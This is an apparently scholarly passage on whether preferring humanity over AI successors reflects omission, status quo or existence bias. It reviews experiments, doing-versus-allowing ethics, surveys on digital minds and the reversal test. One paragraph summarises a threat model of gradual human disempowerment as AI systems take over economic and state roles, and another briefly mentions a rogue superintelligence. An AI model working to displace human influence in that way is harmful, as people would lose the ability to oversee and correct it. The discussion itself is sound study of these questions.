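A defender of replacement might answer that the successors could be free of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* describes the AI's verdict as being about biological existence, at least in its current form, and Metzinger himself thinks governments should fund research into whether a self-conscious AI could reliably avoid suffering. If it could, the AI's argument would count against humanity but not against such successors. But the objection to humanity would then rest on the claim that human lives are bad, and the craving would explain only why people don't notice. The argument would also rank an empty planet above humanity. To rank the successors above the empty planet, their defender must hold that good lives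 are worth bringing into existence, which is the kind of judgment that Metzinger's charge puts in doubt.

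## Omission bias, and replacing humanity versus letting it fade

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from not acting. It could affect judgments about the end of humanity, which might come about through either action or inaction. People might decide to hand the world over to successors, or they might have too few children for many generations and do nothing about it. Someone who is horrified by a handover but untroubled by a long decline in births may care less about losing humanity than about how it is lost.

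Much of the early research on omission bias concerned vaccines. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment published in 1990. Participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. They gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to live would accept any figure below 10. Most participants answered well below 9, and their average limit was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Of 41 people given a similar choice in 1994, about a fifth said they would probably refuse a vaccine that killed 1 child in 10,000, and about half said the same of one that killed 9.

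Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* questions whether vaccination studies reveal either an omission or a bias. Critics have objected that people may hold inflexible beliefs about risking a child's life, and that weighing one small probability against another is harder than choosing whether to vaccinate.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used simpler stories. In one, John, a club tennis player, is due to meet the champion Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. John recommends the dressing in some endings, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In the other story, a witness to a car accident either lies to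 the police or silently lets them blame the innocent driver. 39 students (68%) rated silence as less bad, and none rated it as worse. Many students explained that John does less to cause the harm if he stays silent.

People usually have good reason to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, since an act tends to reveal a stronger intention. Spranca and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intentions were the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence, and none judged the reverse. This is a much smaller share than in the first version, though other changes to the questions may explain part of the drop.

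One scenario, a medical choice, involved no one else's intentions. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. A second version swapped the two risks. Across both versions, 48 participants rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. Yet when doing nothing carried the greater risk, they preferred it in only 13% of comparisons, so the bias lowered their opinion of treatment more often than it changed which option they favoured.

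Later work broadly confirms this. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, gave the tennis and accident stories to 313 Americans, who each read only one ending per story and so could not compare acting with staying silent. Participants still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, by just under half a standard deviation. But they also saw the acts as more intentional, so some of this gap may reflect a reasonable inference about motives. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for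 this.

Baron and Ritov found that people mainly penalise acts that lead to the worse of two outcomes. When the act led to the better outcome, the penalty shrank or disappeared. In a scenario about trade policy and unemployment it reversed, with 55% of participants rating action above inaction and 30% doing the opposite. A person who fully accepts that the successors' world would be better should therefore show little omission bias against the replacement offer. The vaccine experiments suggest an exception. A vaccine that saves more children than it kills also leads to the better outcome, but many people seem to count deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from the disease. They may likewise count the loss of humanity separately from the successors' good lives.

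### Separating inaction from the status quo

Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated the two with scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. Participants preferred inaction even when it brought change. They showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action, and they still preferred inaction when both options led to something new. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias causes at least part of what researchers had measured as status quo bias.

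Their 1994 experiments gave mixed evidence on whether people still favor the status quo when doing nothing isn't an option. In one, 89 people imagined having high cholesterol. Their level would change whichever medicine they took, and all the medicines had the same cost and side effects. In some questions they had to choose between staying with their current medicine and switching. In others the pharmacy would keep supplying the current medicine unless they asked for a change. When doing nothing was possible, 44% rated it above switching to get the same result, and 22% rated switching higher. When they had to choose, 30% favored staying and 25% favored switching, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

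Another of the experiments did find a separate status quo effect. Participants rated decisions about pension funds and trade policy on a scale from −100 to 100, and their ratings were about seven or eight points higher when the decision kept the interest rate or the unemployment rate exactly where it was. Baron and Ritov also report that Maurice Schweitzer found a status quo bias when neither option was an omission. Bar-Hillel's respondents liked policies better when they believed them to be in force, and they weren't choosing whether to act either.

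People therefore seem to favor both inaction and the status quo, but the preference for inaction appears more consistently in these experiments. That weakens the bias argument against people who refuse the replacement offer. If much of the evidence for status quo bias concerns inaction, it is better evidence that people are reluctant to *replace* humanity than that they overvalue humanity because it already exists.

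### Two defaults for humanity

A researcher can tell these tendencies apart by reversing what happens if nobody acts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, illustrates this method with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. People may refuse to push him because they follow a rule against killing or because they prefer not to act. In the reversed case, the man is already falling and his body would stop the trolley, but a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who cares about protecting the man should grab him, so a person who neither pushes nor grabs seems to favour inaction.

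The example of the man on the bridge can be adapted by putting humanity in his place. In one case, humanity will survive unless people agree to hand over to successors, and in the other, it will fade out unless people step in. In both cases, if humanity ends, successors with equally good lives follow it.

| What happens by default | If people do nothing | If people act |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Humanity continues. *Omission bias and status quo bias both favour this.* | Successors replace humanity. *Neither bias favours this.* |
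| Humanity fades out | Successors inherit the world. *Omission bias favours this.* | Humanity continues. *Status quo bias favours this.* |

"Status quo" here means the present state, in which humans exist, not the present course of events, which in the bottom row leads to humans disappearing.

The bottom row is less familiar, but two developments could bring it about. The simpler one is falling births. If every generation were three quarters the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to fewer than a thousand after 56 generations, or nearly 1,700 years. Nobody would have to decide that humanity should end, and each generation could leave the problem to the next.

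The other development is a slow loss of influence to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will need people less, and people will have less leverage to correct them. The decisions that lead there can be small and understandable, as when a company replaces its staff to keep up with a competitor or a ministry lets software draft its rules. People might live on for a long time after losing their influence, but their survival would depend on systems that had no particular reason to provide for them.

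We can learn more from a person's answers to both rows than from either answer alone. Someone who refuses to replace a surviving humanity and also declines to rescue a fading one has chosen inaction twice, which points to omission bias. If someone refuses the replacement but supports the rescue, omission bias can't explain the rescue, although status quo bias, loyalty to human beings or a good reason for keeping them could. To separate these explanations, one would have to ask about a world where the successors are already in place. Choosing the successors both times suggests that the person thinks their world would be better, or perhaps likes novelty. Agreeing to replace a thriving humanity but rescuing a fading one would be odd, and might reflect a preference for intervening.

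Even group totals would be informative. If 80 of 100 people refuse the handover but only 50 of the same 100 would rescue a fading humanity, at least 30 must have chosen inaction both times.

The method works only if the rescue is harmless. If the only way to raise the birth rate were to force women to have children, a person could respect women's rights and let humanity fade without showing any bias. The question should offer something like cheaper housing and childcare, and state that it would work. The two rows should also match in how long humanity has left and how much people know about the successors. Otherwise people might answer differently for reasons unrelated to acting or not acting.

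### Doing and allowing

Someone who chose inaction twice might deny having any bias. Many moral philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that if this distinction doesn't matter, there is no objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever this would reduce the total number of deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry over our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles.

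Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases the distinction on rights. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning in another. She may surely go to the five. Now suppose she can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Most people think she must not, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Quinn's explanation is that a person's body and life belong to him. If others were allowed to kill him whenever his death would do more good than harm, his life would be at their disposal. So the right not to be killed is harder to override than the right to be rescued.

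Quinn's principle doesn't imply that killing is always worse than letting someone die. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance, and another who comes to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and happily watches. The two men seem equally wicked. Quinn can agree, because neither man has any justification that could override even the weaker right. John at the tennis club has no such justification either. So Quinn's principle gives little support to the students who thought better of John for keeping quiet, and it could still be correct even if those students were biased.

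Opponents argue that the difference between doing and allowing has no moral importance. Spranca and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who observed that there are few ways to bring about a result by acting and many ways to let it happen. John has to say something specific to recommend the dressing, but he can fail to warn Lendl while talking about the weather or buttering a roll. Bennett thought the number of available movements clearly had no moral weight, and he found the other differences between acts and omissions no more significant.

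Defenders can look for a better way to draw the line, and Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reviews several attempts. In one of them, Philippa Foot distinguished starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events from letting one run its course. On her account, a doctor who switches off a respirator allows the patient to die, although flicking a switch is an action. By the same reasoning, a government that ended a successful programme of support for parents would allow humanity to fade, even though ending it takes a decision and a vote.

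A second objection is that the case for the distinction rests on intuitions about examples, and philosophers may have the same biases as everyone else. Moral intuitions do shift with wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants, found that describing the same moral choice in positive rather than negative terms moved judgments by half a standard deviation on average. The effect fell to about a fifth of a standard deviation after a correction for publication bias. This is a reason for caution about finely balanced cases, but it hardly explains away a judgment as firm as the one about the man trapped on the road.

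The experiments on omission bias can't settle the matter either. Spranca and colleagues say they assume there is no moral difference between acts and omissions in their stories, and they call the students' answers biased on that assumption, so using those answers to argue against the distinction is circular. The medical choice is better evidence of error, because the participants also considered it from the patient's own point of view. A patient who prefers a 20% risk of brain damage to a 15% risk raises her own chance of harm, and nobody else's rights are at stake.

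Long-term effects create a further problem. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) mentions an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Even driving to the shops changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born, and some of the resulting events will be terrible and others wonderful. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the benefits can't cancel the harms, because doing good doesn't have the special importance that the principle gives to doing harm. A person who took the principle seriously would then have a strong reason to do as little as possible. Its defenders could reply that only foreseeable harms deserve the extra weight. That reply would excuse the drive to the shops, but not a handover of the world, whose main effect on humanity everyone would foresee.

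### When nobody is killed

The distinction clearly matters if humanity ends by violence. Killing everyone would violate the rights of every living person, and so would sterilising them by force, even if they all died peacefully in old age. If people simply stop having children, it is much harder to identify a victim, because a child who is never conceived can't be deprived of anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people who exist or will exist anyway, so the missing generations are not harmed.

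Under the replacement offer, people freely choose to have fewer children, just as they might if humanity faded out unplanned. Quinn's argument therefore gives no reason to treat an agreed handover differently from an unprevented decline. Something else must explain why someone would reject the handover but let humanity fade, and omission bias is an obvious candidate.

Another explanation is that destroying something valuable is worse than failing to preserve it, even if nobody has a right to it. Most people would think worse of a collector who burned a great painting than of one who let it rot in a damp attic. Perhaps agreeing to end humanity is like burning the painting. But nobody in the replacement offer destroys humanity; couples just don't have children. Using contraception is an act and never finding a partner may not be, but it would be strange to think the end of humanity worse if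 it came about through contraception than if it came about because people didn't find partners. A public agreement to hand over the world looks more like an act, and might express a contempt for humanity that a gradual decline does not. It is fair to object to contempt, but people could also make such an agreement with regret.

Gradual disempowerment is different because it could harm people who are already alive. They could lose their income, their say in government and eventually their safety. Even if each company and ministry contributed only a little, the distinction between doing and allowing harm wouldn't excuse those who stood by. Allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, but it still needs a justification, and some people have a special duty to prevent harm. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown can't defend himself by saying that he didn't push the swimmer in. Governments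 have a similar duty to their citizens, and it is their job to make such decisions, so saying that nobody decided this would be a poor excuse.

### Successors to a humanity already ending

People might also create successors because humanity is ending anyway. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider a slow threat that brings humanity close to extinction, such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable viruses. They hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on their usefulness, and that we should try to prevent their extinction. If we can't, they want us to preserve at least part of that value by building humanoid robots that learn our best characteristics through imitation. An algorithm might choose which characteristics to pass on, since people would probably disagree and have little time to settle their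 disagreements. Drawing on the philosopher Guy Kahane, they reason that if there is no valuable life beyond Earth, the end of life here might end all value in the universe.

This proposal adds a third option to the bottom row of the table, since people who can't save humanity can still choose whether anyone follows it. Building the robots is an act, but it displaces nobody, and the vaccine research suggests that people would find such an act easier to accept. Omission bias fell sharply when participants learned that the children who would die from the vaccine would otherwise have died from the flu. Similarly, someone may consistently refuse to replace a healthy humanity but gladly build successors to a dying one, just as people make wills without wanting to die sooner.

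Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly. The effort might do more good if people spent it on preventing the catastrophe, including one caused by AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler replies that we would expect any AI systems that could protect the successors from it to be able to protect humanity too. But he also thinks that planning only for success could be irresponsible, and he treats the proposal as a kind of insurance. Insurance is sensible if it takes few resources and doesn't make the disaster more likely. If the robots used up resources that could have saved humanity, their builders would share responsibility for its end, and the choice would begin to look like replacing humanity.

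Erler also doubts whether the insurance would secure anything of value. Lavazza and Vilaça require the successors to be conscious or rational, which allows for successors that are rational but not conscious. Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we wrote brilliant books or played superb chess without being aware of it. He sees equally little value in a world of brilliant machines with no one to experience any of it. He therefore recommends reading the proposal as a case for conscious successors. This would make the insurance far more valuable but also much harder to arrange, since people would first have to learn how to build a conscious machine and how to tell that they had succeeded.

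## How people judge human extinction and replacement

The second premise of the bias argument is that people refuse the replacement offer because of tendencies like those in the experiments on investments, chocolate and vaccines. Psychologists have started to study what people think about the end of humanity, but most of their evidence concerns extinction in which nobody replaces humans.

### Parfit's question

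Parfit, who thought a war that kills everyone far worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity, predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction on members of the British and American public and on Oxford students, 2,507 people by their count. Participants compared three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
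- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone

The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and everyone dying as the worst then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad", because they judged the deaths of the remaining 20% and the loss of humanity's future to be worse than the deaths of the first 80%.

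Other participants read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, which the researchers chose because their extinction would have little effect on people. In another, it sterilized people but killed nobody. In the reminder version, the deaths were the same as in the original, but the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe. In the utopia version, humanity would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression, unless everyone died, in which case all human knowledge and culture would be lost.

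The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column covers a separate group of 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
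| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how the public judges extinction. Schubert and colleagues think that people picture the victims, and by number of victims, 80% dead is already most of the way to the worst possible outcome. The zebra and sterilisation versions draw less attention to immediate suffering, and the reminder draws attention to the future. The sterilisation result is the least secure, because the difference from the original version was not quite statistically significant in the American sample. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert adds that views on how bad extinction is may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about it.

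### What existence bias would have predicted

Most people did not find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, although someone with a strong existence bias towards humanity would be expected to. Such a person should find the loss of the species terrible in addition to the deaths, and only a catastrophe that kills everyone causes that loss.

This counts against an overwhelming bias, but the test can miss a weaker one. Suppose a participant counts the death of each hundredth of the world's population as one unit of badness. The lesser catastrophe then has a badness of 80. Killing the survivors adds 20, plus whatever she adds for the end of the species, so she will call extinction uniquely bad only if that extra amount is more than 60. Someone who thought the end of humanity was in itself as bad as the deaths of half the people on Earth would add 50 and still answer with the majority. The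 low figures in the top row of the table are therefore compatible with considerable attachment to the species, whether that comes from bias or from a better reason.

The differences between the versions are more informative, because humanity exists in every version that isn't about zebras, so existence bias should affect answers to all of those about equally. Yet the British share rose from 23% to 77% when the description included a wonderful future. That future doesn't exist, and it differs from the present in every respect that people might have grown used to, so a fondness for existing things doesn't explain well why they would mourn its loss. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues also found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51). People seem to care a lot about what the future would contain.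 Existence bias might still add a constant amount to everyone's judgment, which comparisons between these versions could not detect.

Judgments about zebras are the best evidence for existence bias, because the bias could favour any existing species, whereas loyalty to humanity can't explain concern for zebras. Nearly half of the British participants thought losing the last fifth of the zebras was worse than losing the first four-fifths, so many people do seem to mind the loss of a species as such, at least when the deaths don't distract them. But they may have valued the variety of nature, or simply liked zebras. To test whether existence mattered, researchers could ask people how much worse the world is without an equally attractive animal that never evolved.

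Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In both public samples, people who avoided these answers more often were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. If people reached this view by hastily inferring "ought" from "is", one might expect careful thinkers to hold it less often. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and people who think carefully about puzzles may not think carefully about extinction.

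None of these answers shows whether a participant would accept the replacement offer. The utopia version added peace, happiness, knowledge and culture to what was at stake, and successors could have all of them. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad because it would prevent a wonderful future may therefore accept the offer, while someone who gave the majority answer in the original version may refuse it out of loyalty to human beings.

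People's main reasons for opposing extinction do not necessarily apply to replacement by non-human successors. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad, 6% to 10% said it would be good, and the rest, more than a fifth of each sample, said neither. When American participants rated a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, they gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. A painless replacement would avoid the pain, and successors could carry on the progress. The duty would count against replacement only if future generations have to be human,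 or if people already owe something to human beings who might never be born.

Coleman and colleagues found that people thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one but tended to call both bad. Suffering therefore doesn't fully explain their objection, which could also come from regret for lost progress, attachment to the species or bias. Asking people for their reasons may not separate these, because people can be biased without noticing it, as the chocolate experiment suggests.

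### Surveys about machines and altered humans

Polls on the fear of extinction don't measure whether people think a flourishing machine civilisation would be worse than ours. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives has stayed almost level, at 44%. But a person can dread being killed by AI and have no opinion on whether such a civilisation would be worse.

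The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a wave with 1,099 American adults. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds into computers. The ban figures exclude people who had no opinion.

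This resembles what a status quo bias would produce. The *AI policy insights* essay mentions such a bias as a possible cause, along with fear of losing control, prejudice against minds made of other materials, and a wish to keep human beings distinctive. The survey couldn't distinguish these causes, because nobody read a version in which enhanced humans were already normal. Omission bias is unlikely to explain the support for bans, since governments would have to act to impose them.

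In one of the questions on uploading, respondents read that some people think uploaded humans would use fewer resources, live longer without disease and be better able to improve the world, while others think they would no longer be truly human. This is closer to the replacement offer than a bare question about a ban. But respondents could reject the benefits as mere opinion, and many would regard an uploaded person as the same person in a new form. Religion may also affect their answers. The study *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who believed in an afterlife, and people who felt strongly that their own lives mattered in the universe, were more likely to condemn mind uploading. Someone who thinks the soul would not survive the transfer would have just as strong an objection in a world full of uploads.

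Doubt about machine minds is another possible cause. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience. The experts also expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. People who don't believe that a machine can be happy will prefer the human world for that reason, even if the replacement offer assumes happy machines. Consistent with this, Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents who attributed more of a mind to language models were less cautious about developing AI. This pattern could also arise because fear of AI makes people reluctant to attribute minds to the models.

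Believing that a machine has a mind doesn't necessarily make people want more such machines. The Sentience Institute's survey summary, *Public opinion on AI safety*, reports that 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs would deserve to be treated with respect, but 69% supported a ban on developing them. Both moral concern for AIs and support for bans on sentience-related technology rose between 2021 and 2023. A person can consistently hold both views, just as someone who loves children can advise a friend in a desperate situation not to have any.

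In a more recent experiment, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined coming to believe that their company's largest model had subjective experience. Support for the project was 54% in the control version, 56% in the version with safeguards and 22% in the version without them. The conscious model already existed in all three versions, so the drop in support came from the prospect of harm.

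*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which just over 2,000 Americans did not regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. It is therefore risky to assume that people reject a supposedly better future only because it is new. They may doubt that it would be better, and the replacement offer rules out that doubt.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an AIMS question in which respondents chose the better universe, with "one without humans" among the answers. It has the right form because it is about what is better rather than what anyone should do. But it doesn't specify whether the universe without humans is empty or full of happy machines.

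### An experiment that would test the premise

No published study appears to have asked the public about the replacement offer itself, or to have varied whether humans or their successors already exist. Researchers could easily do both by describing two possible civilisations on a distant planet, one human and one of conscious machines. The two would be the same size, last the same time, and live equally well by the participant's own standards. Some participants would read that the humans are already there and that the machines could peacefully follow them. Others would read the same story with the roles reversed, and a third group would read that the planet is empty and that either civilisation could arise on it. Everyone would then say which civilisation it would be better for the planet to have.

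Setting the story far away makes it easier to imagine that machines came first. Asking which outcome would be better, rather than what anyone should do, helps keep omission bias out of the answers. This table uses invented figures to show what different results would mean.

| Share preferring the human civilisation | Humans already exist | Neither exists yet | Machines already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
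| Status quo preference only | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Preference for humans only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 60% |

In the top row, people favour whichever civilisation already exists and have no preference if neither does. In the middle row, they favour humans by three to one, whichever civilisation was there first. The bottom row combines the two tendencies. Of every 90 people who side with an existing humanity, 75 would still side with humanity if neither civilisation existed, so the status quo accounts for the other 15. A critic could then discount a sixth of the support for humanity as status quo bias, but would need a different argument against the rest. A study with 250 people in each group, about as many as Schubert and colleagues had for each version in Britain, would very probably detect a difference of 15 percentage points.

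Researchers could then improve the machines' lives step by step, as the replacement offer does, and record how much better those lives must be before participants prefer the machines. If participants demanded a far larger improvement when humans already lived on the planet than when it was empty, the difference would measure how much they would give up to keep the status quo.

A constant preference for humans might reflect partiality towards one's own kind or lingering doubt that the machines feel anything. Researchers could test for such doubt by asking participants whether they accepted the description of the machines, or by replacing the machines with biologically altered humans. Existence bias might also affect all three groups, because every participant comes from a world where humans exist and may have concluded long ago that humans should exist. Comparing two invented non-human species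 would at least show how strongly people favour the species that already exists when they belong to neither.

Even a result like the one in the top row would support only the second premise, because people who share Cohen's view would answer the same way.

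## The reversal test

The third premise of the bias argument is that people have no good reason to refuse the replacement offer once they set aside their tendency to favour existing things. The reversal test is a way to demand such a reason from those who refuse. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised it for a dispute about making humans more intelligent, where it is easiest to follow.

Suppose scientists have a safe and affordable genetic treatment that raises intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can calculate how a cleverer population would live or whether it would live better, so everyone relies partly on intuition. Some critics expect that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent deadlier weapons. Supporters find this pessimism odd, since hardly anyone objects to schools, and they suspect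 a bias against the new. The critics could reply that supporters are biased in favour of the new, which Hofmann (2020) calls "progress bias" in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*.

To break the deadlock, Bostrom and Ord ask the critics whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence by some equally safe method. Most would say no. But anyone who rejects both a small increase and a small decrease seems to think that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a value from which any small change makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord then ask why that should be so. The general procedure has four steps:

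1. Someone judges that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. We ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If she thinks so, she has to explain why no change in the quantity would be an improvement.
4. If she can't, we have reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

Reversing the question can reveal a weak argument without any appeal to bias. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, doubts that a general rise in intelligence would benefit anyone, because higher intelligence improves a person's social status only as long as most others don't share it. He asks what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. But if intelligence mattered only for status, making everyone slightly less intelligent would do no harm. Anyone who thinks it would do harm must believe that intelligence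 has benefits besides status.

### Why the present value would be a coincidence

A graph could plot average intelligence against how good its consequences are for society. The curve would rise and fall, and only its peaks would be local optima. Everywhere else, a small change in intelligence in one direction would make the consequences better, and a small change in the other would make them worse. Such a curve usually has few peaks, so Bostrom and Ord think it would be a coincidence if the present average happened to be at one of them.

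In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) apply the same reasoning to serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. In one experiment, a drug that raises serotonin made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan concluded that serotonin makes moral judgment worse. Kahane and Savulescu reply that, if so, this would be a reason to *lower* serotonin, and that anyone who opposes both raising and lowering it must think the existing level is best.

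They add that there is no single existing level. Some people naturally have more serotonin than others, so if one level is best, many people aren't at it. A critic could answer that society needs a mixture, but it would be a coincidence if the present population had the best mixture. About 1% of people are psychopaths, and Kahane and Savulescu think it absurd to suppose society already has a perfect balance of psychopaths and saints.

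The reasoning is much weaker for large changes. Suppose we measure intelligence on a fixed scale where the present average is 100, and the curve is symmetrical with a single peak at 103. A rise of two points would be an improvement. A rise of ten points would make things worse, because 110 is seven points from the peak and 100 is only three. A fall of ten points would be worse still. Someone who rejected both ten-point changes would therefore be right, even though 100 isn't a local optimum.

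On a hill of this shape, staying at the present value is better than moving a given distance in either direction whenever the top is within half that distance of the present value. If the top is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, this has a 2% chance of being true for a two-point change and a 50% chance for a fifty-point change. Bostrom and Ord accept the general point, noting that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large.

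### What failing the test shows

Bostrom and Ord argue that experiments have found status quo bias in many kinds of judgment, so it is likely to affect some judgments about bioethics too. If opponents of enhancement can't explain why present intelligence is best, the suspicion that they are biased becomes stronger, though Bostrom and Ord don't claim that the test proves it.

Nebel agrees that failing the test is evidence of irrational bias, but points out that this evidence is fallible. A person may have a sound reason that she can't put into words, just as a native speaker can often tell that two word orders are wrong without being able to state the rule that makes a third one right. Someone can also pass the test despite having been biased. She might dislike a proposal because it is new and only later find a good argument against it, which would justify her position even though bias led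 her to it.

Bostrom and Ord also treat a change in someone's considered judgment after the test as evidence that bias had influenced the earlier judgment. In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (2014), Caviola, Mannino and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether people do change their minds. A change of mind would be hard to interpret, because reversing the question also reminds people what intelligence is good for, and some may change their answer only because they can't think of a reply. Caviola and colleagues say that a person who consistently values the status quo for its own sake, even on reflection, isn't mistaken to prefer it. But they think that people who reflect care about the status quo much less than their first intuitions suggest, if at all.

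### Four possible answers

Natural selection could have put a human trait at a local optimum. If a larger or smaller heart relative to the body had worked better, people with such hearts would probably have left more descendants. Bostrom and Ord accept that this may well be true of hearts, but not of intelligence, because our environment has changed too much. A sweet tooth helped people when food was often scarce, but it harms those who can always buy a chocolate bar. Modern life also requires reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material. Some of the old disadvantages of intelligence have shrunk too. The large amount of energy that big brains use matters less when food is plentiful, and caesarean sections have eased the birth canal's limit on the size of a baby's head.

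A trait that would have helped our ancestors may never have evolved if it depended on several mutations occurring together. Reproductive success is also a poor guide to goodness. These points undermine the claim that evolution has found the best level of intelligence, but they don't show that a higher level would be better. Bostrom and Ord don't need to show that, because they are answering someone who says the present level is best.

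A person can also concede that a different value would be better but argue that the transition would be too disruptive to be worthwhile. If children became cleverer, schools might have to redesign their curricula, and some games would become too easy. Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption happens once, while the benefits are permanent. A change that loses 50 units of value at the start and gains 2 units a year makes up the loss after 25 years. Schools already rewrite their curricula often for trivial reasons, and many clever children have less clever parents, yet nobody wishes those children were less talented. But Bostrom and Ord admit that weighing all the drawbacks against the benefits takes intuition, which status quo bias can easily influence. They designed a second version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with this problem.

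Uncertainty is another reason for caution. Suppose a change has a 90% chance of gaining 1 unit of value and a 10% chance of losing 20. It will probably make things better, but on average it loses 1.1 units, so refusing is sensible even if the current level isn't the best one. Bostrom and Ord reply that higher intelligence could also bring large gains that nobody expects, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could never have foreseen gains such as literature, music or humour.

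Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, sees no good reason to think that the cleverer *Australopithecus* would be happier, although it would probably live longer. He notes that people in pre-industrial cultures seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones. Bostrom and Ord could reply that art and understanding are valuable apart from the happiness they bring. But their example is also weak because the people who judge the change to be good are the beings it produced, and existence bias would lead them to approve of it whether or not it was an improvement.

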